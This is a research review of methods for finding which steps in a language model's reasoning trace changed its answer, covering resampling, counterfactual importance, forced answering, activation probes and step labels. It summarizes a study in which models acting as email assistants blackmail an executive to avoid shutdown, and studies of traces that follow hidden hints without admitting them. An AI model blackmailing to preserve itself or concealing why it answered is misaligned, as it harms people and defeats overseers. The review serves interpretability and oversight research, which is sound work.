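A token that the model writes with probability p can't change the chance of success by more than 1 − p. Ko and colleagues classified about 29% of the cliff tokens as "deterministic", meaning the model wrote them with a probability above 0.99. These tokens can lower the chance of success by at most 0.01, yet the test requires an apparent drop of at least 0.18, so nearly all of these apparent drops must be sampling noise. They also found that training a model to avoid deterministic cliffs helped less than training it to avoid the others. They attribute this to the difficulty of changing a near-certain choice, but if the drops weren't real, there was also little to learn from them.

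Fresh rollouts suggest that many of the other cliffs are real. The team took wrong solutions and sampled again from just before and just after the first cliff token. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, 60% of the new continuations were correct when they started before the token and 23% when they started after it. For Qwen3-4B the figures were 38% and 36%, though from only four traces. Deterministic tokens made up 22% of the Llama model's cliffs and 44% of the Qwen model's, which fits the idea that more of the Qwen model's cliffs were noise. The largest of many noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate, so steps picked by their largest measured shift need the same kind of check.

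### Replacing a sentence with a different one

The average in V_(t−1) includes rollouts that repeat step t. If nine in ten do, V_t − V_(t−1) mostly compares the step with itself.

Counterfactual importance, which Bogdan and colleagues introduced, leaves the repeats out. For a sentence S_i, they sample 100 rollouts from just before it, each of which writes its own sentence T_i in that place, and 100 from just after it. An embedding model turns S_i and each T_i into vectors that represent their meaning. The team keeps only the rollouts in which the cosine similarity of the two vectors is below 0.8, the median in their data. They then compare the final answers using the KL divergence:

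importance(S_i) = D_KL( p(answer | T_i differs from S_i) ‖ p(answer | S_i) )

The earlier algebra example shows what the filter does. Suppose that 14 of the 100 rollouts from before step 3 repeat the sign error. (These counts are invented, but they match the earlier continuation values.)

| Rollouts | Answer 6 | Answer 26 | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 from before step 3 | 82 | 12 | 6 |
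| The 86 that don't repeat the error | 80 | 2 | 4 |
| All 100 from after step 3 | 15 | 75 | 10 |

The filter raises the divergence from 1.14 to 1.58. The gap would be much larger if the model usually made this mistake, because the unfiltered rollouts would then look much like the ones from after the step.

This assumes the filter can detect the mistake. The right and wrong versions of step 3 differ by one character, and a general-purpose embedding model might well score them as nearly identical. The filter would then discard the rollouts that get the sign right. Bogdan and colleagues report that sentences containing calculations produced different alternatives less often than planning sentences did. That may be because the context largely determines a calculation, but a filter that misses small numerical differences would have the same effect.

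The filter also leaves less data, and the team warns that the estimates become unreliable when fewer than about 10 rollouts contain a different sentence. A KL divergence can't be negative, unlike a difference in V, so chance differences between two samples push it upwards. A small sample can therefore make a sentence look more important than it is.

### Ideas that come back

After a sentence is removed, the model may express the same idea later, which makes the removed sentence look unimportant. For example, a model that skips "I should check the sign" may write much the same thing three sentences later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures that deal with this.

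Resilience counts how many times one has to remove an idea before it stops reappearing. The procedure resamples from the target sentence and searches the new text for the closest match. If the match is close enough, it resamples from there, and it repeats this until it finds no close match or reaches a set limit. The second measure, counterfactual++ importance, uses the same KL divergence as before but keeps only rollouts in which nothing similar to S_i appears later.

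They tested both measures on a scenario in which a model acting as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. For each of four models, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. By ordinary counterfactual importance, all types of sentence mattered about equally. By the stricter measure, sentences that laid out a plan mattered most, while statements such as "My primary goal is survival" had almost no effect. Those statements were also the easiest to remove, and usually disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling.

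This is good evidence that the talk of survival didn't drive the decision in these traces. The result for planning sentences is harder to interpret because Counterfactual++ selects rollouts by what happens after the sentence. A rollout that never mentions a plan to blackmail is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever the cause, so some of a plan's measured importance may come from the selection. Ordinary counterfactual importance avoids this problem by selecting on the replacement sentence alone, but it doesn't account for ideas that return later in the rollout.

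### The cost, and ways to search faster

The number of tokens that resampling takes is roughly the number of steps, times the rollouts per step, times the average length still to go. Bogdan and colleagues' traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so a typical prefix leaves about 2,100 tokens to write:

144 × 100 × 2,100 ≈ 30 million tokens for one trace

Forced answering on the same trace would need perhaps a thousand tokens. The number of tokens needed for resampling grows with the square of the trace's length, because a longer trace has both more steps and longer rollouts. With the same number of tokens per sentence, resampling a 23,000-token trace, the average length for DeepSeek-R1 on AIME, would take about 900 million tokens. Resampling at every token takes even more for a trace of the same length. Ko and colleagues give the total as about N·T²/2 for N rollouts at each token of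 a T-token trace, or roughly 570 million for 64 rollouts at each token of a 4,208-token trace.

The Phi-4 team used a faster search to find pivotal tokens. They estimated the chance of success at both ends of a stretch of text. If the values differed by less than a threshold, such as 0.2, they left the stretch alone. Otherwise they split it and repeated the procedure on each part, until they reached single tokens. In a 4,096-token trace with one pivotal token, halving each time would require estimates at 14 prefixes instead of 4,096. The team also skipped questions that the model nearly always got right or wrong, because pivotal tokens are rare in those.

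The search misses a rise and a fall that cancel out within the same stretch. The Phi-4 team acknowledged that their method is sure to find every pivotal token only if the chance of success moves mostly in one direction. Ko and colleagues tested a simpler shortcut, comparing the values at the two ends of fixed-length chunks. It found only 41% of their cliff tokens with 4-token chunks and 35% with 32-token chunks. They explain the misses as drops that the model recovers from within the chunk. Noise would look the same, since a single unlucky estimate produces an apparent drop and then an immediate recovery. It would also explain why chunks eight times as long did only slightly worse. If noise is the cause, coarse searches miss less than these figures suggest.

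Bigelow and colleagues found a clearer loss of accuracy in *Forking Fast*. Near forks, with 30 samples per candidate, the error in the estimated distribution rose from 0.07 when they resampled at every fourth token to 0.16 at every sixteenth, and at that wider spacing the estimates effectively missed the fork. Confidence shifts could help even if they are imperfect, because a signal that takes little compute and points to roughly the right region would let researchers concentrate their rollouts there. Macar and colleagues also suggest choosing more carefully where to resample, and think the method currently takes too much compute for real-time monitoring.

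### Turning rollouts into labels

Rollouts can also produce training labels for PRMs. Math-Shepherd (2024) popularized this approach as an alternative to human labelling. As *Athena* describes it, a model called the completer finishes the solution T times from each step. A soft label is the share of completions that reach the correct answer, which is an estimate of V_t. A hard label is 1 if *any* completion reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise.

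A hard label is 1 if even one completion recovers, so it can easily miss a mistake. In the algebra example, V_3 is 0.15 after the sign error. With 8 completions, the chance of at least one recovering is 1 − 0.85⁸, or 73%, so the label would usually mark the mistake as correct. The next step, which is valid given what precedes it, has a V_4 of 0.05 and would get a label of 1 only 34% of the time. Soft labels wouldn't mark the mistake as correct, but they would still score the valid step below the invalid one. Both kinds of label measure the value after a step, whereas the step's own contribution is the *change* in value.

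The labels also depend on the completer. In an example from *Athena*, the task is to find two perfect squares that differ by 133, and the solution so far has wrongly factored 133 as 13 × 10. A weak completer continues from this error and gets a fraction, so the step gets a label of 0. A strong one corrects the factors to 19 × 7 and reaches the correct answer, 205, so the same wrong step gets a label of 1. A correct step can also get a 0 if a weak completer fails to finish the solution.

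*Athena* measured label accuracy on solutions to 50 problems from PRM800K, using 8 completions per step. Labels were 78.2% accurate with a 7-billion-parameter completer and 83.4% accurate with a 72-billion-parameter one. Where the two completers agreed, accuracy was 94.1%. A PRM trained on about 5,000 examples selected this way did almost as well as one trained on 300,000 ordinary rollout labels (75.2% against 75.5% on a visual mathematics benchmark), and producing the smaller set took about one forty-fifth of the GPU time.

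Agreement is a sensible filter for training data, but the steps it discards include errors that a good model can repair and a poor one can't. A PRM trained only on the remaining steps has few examples of these errors to learn from, even though they are the kind a reviewer could help with.

To measure which steps changed the outcome of a particular trace, the natural choice is to generate completions with the model that wrote that trace, using the same sampling settings.

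### Right answers, forced sentences and gradual influence

Even with the right completer and unlimited rollouts, V_t counts every correct answer as a success, including lucky guesses. On a four-option question, a model whose reasoning has failed completely and that guesses at random still has a V_t of 0.25, and a hard label based on 8 completions would mark the step as correct 90% of the time. *Athena* therefore converted multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones before generating labels.

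Some sentences have no natural alternative. Once the model has written x − 16 = 10, it will nearly always write x = 26 next. Resampling can show that the line didn't change the outcome, but not what would have happened without it, because too few rollouts contain a different line.

One response is to force a replacement, as Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) did in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* They replaced steps in successful traces with incompatible ones and regenerated everything after them. A step scored highly if replacing it consistently ruined the solution. On ten questions, the average score was 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it rose to 0.88 after they pruned the traces. They conclude that long traces contain many steps the model doesn't need.

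A model may react differently to its own text than to text it would never have written. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other traces had average effects near zero. The effects were much larger when the team sampled from the model until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning at that point, and some of these insertions eliminated blackmail entirely. On mathematics problems, however, the model's immediate reaction was to carry on as if nothing had happened after 32% of the resampled sentences, compared with 9% of the handwritten ones. A low score after a forced replacement could therefore mean that the step was dispensable, or only that the model ignored or corrected the replacement.

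The outcome may also not depend on any single step. Macar and colleagues gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and chose traces in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied progressively longer openings of each trace into a prompt without the hint, and ran 100 rollouts from each. The share of rollouts that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually as the openings got longer, and seldom jumped at any one sentence. The hint seems to have worked through many small choices, such as how often the model backtracked. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in the hinted traces. A threshold on the size of individual shifts could exclude every sentence in such a trace, even though the sentences together changed the answer.

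## Do confidence shifts fall on the steps that changed the outcome?

Confidence shifts sometimes fall on the steps that changed the outcome, but the match is loose and depends on what the confidence is in. When a model has to answer early, its confidence tends to shift at the calculation that produces an answer. Resampled rollouts often show that an earlier step mattered more, such as the plan that led to the calculation. Only a few studies have compared confidence shifts with rollouts directly. Most others compare them with something else, such as the wording of the trace or the effect of deleting a step.

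### Plans and calculations

Bogdan and colleagues measured both forced answers and counterfactual importance on their 20 traces. Half of the traces were correct, and the model solved each problem between 25% and 75% of the time. A language model sorted the sentences into eight types, including planning, computation and "uncertainty management", which covers expressions of doubt and backtracking. At every sentence, the team forced the model to answer 100 times and used the KL divergence to measure how much the distribution of answers had changed since the previous sentence.

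The forced answers shifted most at computation sentences, but counterfactual importance, which compares full rollouts with and without a sentence, was highest for planning and uncertainty management. Attention patterns partly agree with the rollouts. Some of the model's attention heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mainly planning, uncertainty management and self-checking, and seldom computation. But the correlation between this attention and a sentence's effect on later sentences was only 0.22.

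The two measures disagree because a model that has to answer at once can't carry out its plan, however good the plan is. An example is the paper's problem of finding how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Five digits at four bits each would make 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19. The steps and readings below are invented. V_0 is 0.50, and the forced-answer probability of 19 starts at 0.10.

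| Step | Text | V_t | Change in V_t | Forced-answer probability of 19 | Change in that probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five digits at four bits each would give 20 bits. | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| 2 | Let me check by converting to decimal and comparing with powers of 2. | 0.88 | +0.48 | 0.06 | +0.02 |
| 3 | 6 × 65,536 = 393,216 and 6 × 4,096 = 24,576. | 0.89 | +0.01 | 0.07 | +0.01 |
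| 4 | With the last three digits, the total is 419,430. | 0.92 | +0.03 | 0.15 | +0.08 |
| 5 | 2¹⁸ = 262,144 and 2¹⁹ = 524,288, so the number lies between them. | 0.98 | +0.06 | 0.90 | +0.75 |
| 6 | So it has 19 bits. | 1.00 | +0.02 | 0.99 | +0.09 |

Step 2 changed the outcome, because without it the model would often have stopped at 20. Yet the forced answer hardly changes at step 2 and jumps at step 5, which is a comparison. The model would nearly always have made that comparison once it had the plan. A reviewer who looked only at step 5 would find correct arithmetic and learn nothing about how the model moved on from its first answer.

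The length of the delay depends on the problem and on how confidence is measured. If the model could do the remaining work in the few tokens before its answer, the forced answer would change as soon as the plan appeared. A probe can instead be trained to predict the model's eventual answer. If it were perfectly calibrated and used all the information in the prefix, the probability it gave each answer would equal the share of rollouts ending in that answer, and its prediction would jump at step 2. Real probes are less accurate than this, and nobody has measured how much less on long traces. The result from Bogdan and colleagues is therefore stronger evidence against forced answering than against confidence shifts in general.

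In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) estimated how each step changed the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer, right or wrong. They ran 50 rollouts from each prefix, fitted a curve made of flat segments, and called a step consequential if it was at least 95% likely to have changed that chance by more than 0.1. In correct traces from Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, computation and uncertainty-management steps were most often consequential.

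Uncertainty management ranks high in both studies, but computation does not. One possible reason is that Du and colleagues split traces at blank lines, so a single step can contain both a plan and the calculation that follows it. Another is that their model is much smaller. If a model often makes arithmetic errors, a calculation can determine whether its answer is right. For a more reliable model, the result is nearly certain once it has a plan. If this second explanation is right, forced-answer shifts would lag further behind the steps that decide the outcome as models improve.

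### Comparing shifts with rollouts

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) tests confidence shifts against continuation values directly. Its aim is to choose where to branch a trace during reinforcement learning, and branches are most informative where the chance of success changes. At line breaks in the trace, the main method appends "So the final answer is" and records the 20 likeliest next tokens. It then compares each distribution with the one before, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

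JS(p, q) = ½ · D(p ‖ m) + ½ · D(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q) / 2

D is the KL divergence. JS gives the same value in either direction and never exceeds log 2, so a single token that drops off the list can't dominate the comparison. The paper also tries two measures based on activations. One of these three measures ranked first in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, ahead of next-token entropy, fixed positions and a language model that judged the steps.

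This is the best evidence so far that confidence shifts track changes in the chance of success. But the comparison is with weak alternatives, and the belief-based methods had three chances to come first in each combination. A forced answer can easily beat entropy and still lag behind the plan. The lag may matter less here, because the method scores at most 16 evenly spaced line breaks during training, and the stretch between two of them can contain both a plan and the calculation that completes it.

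One competition problem shows the forced-answer method's advantage over entropy, and also how hard that advantage is to measure. The trace had 128 line breaks, and each method chose ten. The absolute changes in V_t at the chosen points summed to 1.56 for the forced-answer method and 0.44 for entropy. Six of the ten points chosen by entropy were in a stretch where every rollout was already correct.

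Noise probably accounts for much of the difference. Each value is estimated from 16 rollouts per prefix. Where the true value stays at 0.5, two such estimates differ by 0.14 on average, so the differences at ten randomly chosen points would add up to about 1.4 by chance. In the settled stretch, where every rollout is correct, the noise is zero. A method can therefore score well just by avoiding the settled stretch. Avoiding it is useful, because steps after the outcome is fixed aren't worth labeling, but a high score is much weaker evidence that the method finds the right step within the unsettled part.

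Activations may offer a more direct way to measure how a model's likely answers change. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, used Bigelow and colleagues' token-by-token resampling to estimate the distribution of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers at each token. They then trained a linear probe to predict that distribution from the activations at the token. On ten algebra word problems, the probe's average error, measured as KL divergence, was 0.11, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer.

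The probe might have learned this from the meaning of the text alone. To check, the team ran the same text through a different model, Google's Gemma-2 2B, and trained a probe on its activations. That probe's error was 0.19. They conclude that the original model's activations may contain information about where it is heading that is not in the text. The gap in error fits that conclusion, but Gemma is also smaller and may represent the text less well.

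A larger problem is that the test used other token positions rather than new questions. The distribution of answers stays nearly constant over long stretches, so a probe could do well by recognising which stretch a token belongs to. It could then have a low average error and still be wrong at the few tokens where the distribution jumps, which are the ones that matter for choosing steps.

Zur and colleagues also tried to change the outcome by steering the model towards a particular answer. They took the difference between the average activations of responses that ended in that answer and those that didn't, and added it to the model's activations as it wrote. In a question about reselling a book, the correct answer was a 3% profit, but sampling the word "loss" at token 114 made a 3% loss by far the most likely answer. Steering towards the correct answer often worked before that token and almost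 never worked after it. The correlation between steering success and the original probability of the answer was 0.57 on a logarithmic scale. The experiment covers only four examples, but it suggests that a large shift can mark a point after which the answer is harder to change, so a correction may need to come before it.

### Visible changes of mind

If confidence shifts reflect real changes in the model's answer, we might expect the text to show those changes too. *Reasoning Theater* looked for them in text from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a broad test that depends mainly on recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

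The team first compared three ways to predict the model's final answer partway through a trace: the attention-pooling probe, forced answering, and another language model that read the text so far and could reply that no answer was evident yet. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the beginning, while the text-reading model caught up only later. The team calls this performative reasoning, meaning that the text reads like deliberation although the answer is already predictable from the reasoning model's internal state. On a question about the term "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 went through the four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed above 90%.

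This mismatch was smaller on harder questions. It was measured by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy changed over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference in slope was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so about half the mismatch remained on the harder questions. Among the DeepSeek models, the probe could also predict the final answer earlier in the trace for the largest model than for the smaller ones. More capable models may therefore show fewer shifts that an overseer could use on the same questions.

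A language model then marked inflections, the paper's term for visible backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. These were about twice as common in traces where the model was less certain. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.020 inflections per step in traces where the probe's confidence never dropped below 90%, and 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.053 and 0.096.

The abstract makes the stronger claim that inflections occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief. The overall rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.038 per step, which implies that the consistently confident traces contained roughly 15% of the inflections and about 28% of the steps. Inflections were therefore less common in those traces, but far from absent. The other group also includes traces without large shifts, such as one whose confidence rises slowly from 0.85 to 0.95.

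Comparing whole traces also doesn't show whether an inflection and a shift happen at the same time, which is what matters for choosing a step. The paper's section on timing tests whether an inflection follows within ten steps of a 20-point shift in the probability of the leading answer, and whether such a shift follows within ten steps of an inflection.

| Model and questions | Inflections after a shift | Shifts after an inflection |
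|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | Reconsiderations about twice as common as usual | Little or no difference |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | No clear difference | Little or no difference |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | Reconsiderations more common (59% of windows against 35%) | More common |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | Less common than usual | More common |

The probe's reading and the text do not change in a consistent order. For DeepSeek-R1 on the easier questions, the probe's reading tends to change first, while for GPT-OSS the text may change first. The results also depend on the settings. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, the link was strongest for shifts of 50 points and windows of two to ten steps, while for GPT-OSS it appeared mainly in the next step. *Reasoning Theater* concludes that the timing varies between responses, datasets and models. This conclusion is much weaker than the claim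 in the abstract, and it is the more relevant of the two to step-level supervision.

Some of the inconsistency may come from the probe. The team trained it on MMLU-Redux and applied it unchanged to GPQA-Diamond, where it predicted the final answer 68% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS. Many apparent shifts on those questions could therefore be probe errors. In individual traces, confidence shifts can still match the reasoning closely. On a question about the output of a Python 3 statement, DeepSeek-R1 first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, with about 90% confidence. At step 38 it considered the differences between the versions, and both the text and the probe's reading changed.

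Inflections are also a poor standard to test confidence against, because a visible change of mind may not affect the outcome. *Reasoning Theater* ran no rollouts, so it can't show whether the shifts or the inflections fell on steps that changed the outcome. Du and colleagues describe a geometry problem in which the model twice stops to suggest that it has made an error, in passages that look equally important. The first time, its chance of reaching its eventual answer doesn't change. The second time, it finds a wrong sign in a coordinate, and the chance rises from about 52% to 94%.

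*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It counts a change of course only if the trace contains both a verbal cue and a real revision of the plan. Such changes appeared in about 5% of DeepSeek-R1's traces on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and traces with one were usually less accurate than the rest. The changes may not have caused the lower accuracy, since a model probably reconsiders more often on harder problems. Still, a word like "wait" is weak evidence that anything improved, and a confidence shift without such a word nearby could still be real.

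### Reading importance from activations

A probe can try to identify important steps directly, without tracking confidence. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network as a probe on the activations at each step of correct mathematics traces. Across five reasoning models and two sets of problems, the probe separated important steps from removable ones at least 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It used only the step and the text before it, so it could in principle run while the model was still writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged the steps from the text without training for the task, was right at most 60% of the time.

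The meaning of this result depends on how the team decided which steps were important. They deleted steps from a trace, forced the model to answer from what was left, and accepted the deletion if at least four out of five answers were correct and the shortened trace was still reasonably probable for the model. To choose which steps to delete, they used gradients that estimate how much one step influences another. They first deleted steps with little influence on the answer and labeled them "removable". They labeled the steps they could never delete "important" and left those deleted later unlabeled.

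For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the larger problem set, only about half of the steps examined had a label. The 80% accuracy therefore applies to the clearest cases, but a working monitor would also have to handle the rest.

The result could also have been circular, because the gradients used to make the labels come from the same model as the activations. To check this, the team made new labels by deleting steps in random order and retrained the probes. Accuracy was between 75% and 83%, so the result doesn't depend on the gradients.

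Deleting a step still measures something different from resampling it. In the base-16 example, deleting step 2, the plan, leaves the calculations in place, so the model can still arrive at 19 and the plan would probably count as removable. If step 5 is deleted instead, the model has to work out the number of binary digits in 419,430 without writing anything down, and may well fail. Deletion therefore favours the same kind of step as forced answering, as expected from a test that uses forced answers.

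Nikankin and colleagues have good evidence that activations can be used to identify the steps the finished argument depends on. They did not test whether activations can also be used to identify the steps that changed the outcome, and their probe predicts importance, not a shift in confidence. A probe on a different model's activations predicted the importance labels about as well when that model was given the same trace. Outsiders who can see a full trace might therefore be able to estimate this kind of importance with an open model.

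### Trajectories that stay flat or move late

Many traces end with a long stretch in which confidence hardly changes. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) examined answer probabilities at the end of each step in several families of reasoning models. The traces typically went from temporary guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Later steps left the probability of the final answer unchanged. Stopping once the answer had stabilized shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

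*Reasoning Theater* reports similar savings. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU-Redux and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens. These results support using a large shift to find the point after which little remains to supervise, but they don't identify the step that caused the answer. In the base-16 example, the plan appears at step 2 and the confident answer only at step 5.

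Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the flat stretches matter in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. They used a logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to activations from its earlier layers, to estimate the probability of the correct answer after each step. They called a step aligned if the probability was above 0.3 and the correct answer had already appeared in the text, or if neither was true. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, an average of 61.9% of steps were aligned, and 58.0% of the mismatches they detected were steps where the probability barely changed.

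Some of the early "commitment" in the first figure may be only guessing, because a coin flip on a question with two possible answers would pass the threshold of 0.3. Steps also count as aligned when neither the reading nor the text has reached the correct answer, and those steps provide little information about timing.

The experiments that edited the reasoning text are more informative. Cutting the trace at a flat step gave accuracy 0.078 higher than cutting it at a random step. Replacing the text of flat steps changed accuracy by only 0.002, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. So most flat steps seem to have had little influence on the answer.

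Cutting the trace at steps with large jumps also did no harm on average, which was less expected. Li and colleagues suggest that many of these jumps mark the completion of a commitment. This fits the example, where nothing after step 5 is needed. But cutting a trace at a step tests whether the later text is necessary, so it can't show whether the jump itself changed the outcome or only completed work that earlier steps had made likely.

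Late jumps in confidence are ambiguous in the same way. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tracked the forced-answer probability of the final answer on multiple-choice questions about common sense, analytical reasoning and science. They compared instruction-tuned models, models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, and "distilled" models, which are trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model's traces. The distilled models changed their initial answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the reasoning models.

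Confidence trajectories were mostly flat for the instruction-tuned models and often flat for Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model. For the distilled models, confidence frequently rose sharply at the end, often on the last step. The team takes this as a sign that the model needed the whole trace, but forced answering would also show a late rise if an early plan had settled the outcome and the last step merely stated the result. Without rollouts, we can't tell which explanation is right.

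Whether confidence shifts or stays flat during a trace does not reliably show whether the trace gives the real reasons for the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added misleading cues to the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular option, and looked at cases where the model switched to that option. In some distilled models, confidence in the option climbed over the course of the trace even when the trace never mentioned the cue. The text apparently helped lead the model to the answer while omitting the reason. In QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, confidence was high and steady throughout some traces that openly acknowledged the cue.

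Sometimes confidence stays flat because the model had largely decided before it wrote anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how two reasoning models decide whether to call an external tool. A linear probe on the activations just before the first reasoning token predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.90 for both models on each of two benchmarks. The AUC dipped at about 5% of the way through the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. In over 80% of cases, the probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction afterwards.

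The early signal also appears to influence the decision. Adding or subtracting a "call a tool" direction in the activations flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. The trace often included a justification for the new decision. When asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't. With the direction added, it reasoned that the volume control must be the right tool and set the volume to 100. The team kept applying the change while the model wrote, so the experiment doesn't prove that the initial state alone determines the decision. It does show that a fluent chain of steps can result from a cause that doesn't appear in any of them.

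### What an overseer can infer

A large shift in forced answers suggests that the answer became available around that point, but the step that made it likely may be several steps earlier, so it is best to check the preceding steps too. In the base-16 example, checking only the step with the shift would miss the plan, but checking the four steps ending with that one would catch it. Rollouts from the start of each of those steps could then show where the outcome changed. A large shift in a probe's prediction of the final answer may be closer to the decisive step if the probe is accurate on that kind of question. Neither kind of shift shows whether the step was valid.

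A small shift is weak evidence that a step didn't matter. The step may be routine, or it may be a plan whose effect can't yet be detected by forcing the model to answer. It may also be one of many small influences that add up, as with the hidden hints that Macar and colleagues studied. Du and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode reached its wrong answers gradually in 59% of cases, with no single step responsible for half the rise in confidence. Only 24% of cases had a step that was. A rule that selects the largest shift would return a step from each gradual trace, but fixing that step might achieve little. For these traces, it would be more useful to track the total change over a longer stretch.

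If confidence is high from the start and never shifts, the cause of the answer is more likely to be in the prompt or in what the model learned during training than in any step of the trace. An overseer could remove a suspected cue from the prompt and see whether the answer changes, or check the answer independently. If confidence stays low until the final statement, forced answering has probably missed the progress along the way, and the overseer has to choose which steps to check using rollouts or another signal. Steps that follow a stable, confident answer are the safest to skip if the aim is to find out what determined the answer, but someone who wants every statement in the trace to be true still has to read them.

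## Can internal states locate the step at which a solution failed?

When a solution ends in a wrong answer, a reviewer needs to know which step to look at, but so far no single probe has found that step more reliably than a guess based on the length of the trace. The most thorough test is *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026). In it, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues looked for the step after which the model could no longer recover. Other researchers report more success in finding the first *invalid* step, a different target that is easier in one respect.

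### Three kinds of failure

A failed trace doesn't always contain a step that ruined it. The problem may have been too hard from the start, or the model may have had a fair chance of success right up to the end. To separate these cases, Subhnil and colleagues define the best reachable value, which is the highest continuation value at the current step or any later step of the same trace:

V*_t = max(V_t, V_(t+1), …, V_T)

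Step 0 is the question alone, and T is the last step. A prefix counts as unrecoverable once V*_t is 0.1 or less. The team used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to sample four traces for nearly all of about 36,000 hard math problems. They then ran 8 or 16 rollouts from about 60% of the steps in each wrong trace.

| Type of failure | Definition | Share of wrong traces, 4B | Share of wrong traces, 8B |
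|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | V*_t is already 0.1 or less at step 0 | 56% | 53% |
| Single-step failure | V*_t first falls to 0.1 or less at a later step | 39% | 38% |
| Near miss | V*_t stays above 0.1 to the end | 5% | 9% |

The paper calls a single-step failure a PIT. The failing step is the first one at which the prefix value V*_t is 0.1 or less.

In the earlier example, 3(x − 2) − 2(x − 5) = 10, the model makes a sign error at step 3, collects terms at step 4 and ends at x = 26. In a second version, it corrects the sign error at step 5, writing x + 4 = 10, but then makes another error and concludes that x = 14. The values are invented.

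| After step | V_t, first version | V*_t, first version | V_t, second version | V*_t, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 3 (sign error) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 6 | – | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The failing step is step 4 in the first version and step 6 in the second. The sign error isn't the failing step in either version, because 15% of rollouts still recover after step 3.

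The name "single-step failure" is slightly misleading, because the best reachable value just before the failing step is usually already low. Many of these traces may have become less likely to succeed gradually and only crossed the threshold at that step. Some capability gaps may also be artefacts of the token limit. Each rollout was limited to 4,096 tokens, compared with about 16,000 for the original traces, so the model may sometimes have run out of tokens on a problem it could solve.

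### Detecting a wrong answer

The team first trained a small transformer as a probe on final answers. At each step, it takes the activations from two of the model's layers and outputs the probability that the final answer will be correct. At the end of the trace, its AUC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.81 for both models.

A classifier with no access to activations did nearly as well as the probe. It used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked and where the answer appeared, and its AUC was 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. Subhnil and colleagues had decided beforehand that a probe must beat the text classifier by 0.05 to count as using information in the activations, and this probe did not. When they removed the influence of trace length, problem difficulty and three other variables, the probe's AUC dropped to 0.73 and 0.72. But adding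 the probe's score to the text features raised the classifier's AUC by about 0.04, so the activations seem to contain some information that those features miss.

Part of what remains may still be how difficult the problem is for that particular model. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, studied this problem in AI agents that attempt the same task several times. A predictor given only the agent's failure rate on each task, and nothing about the run itself, had an AUC of up to 0.945 across all tasks but 0.50, which is chance, within a single task. Monitors using the early part of a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task.

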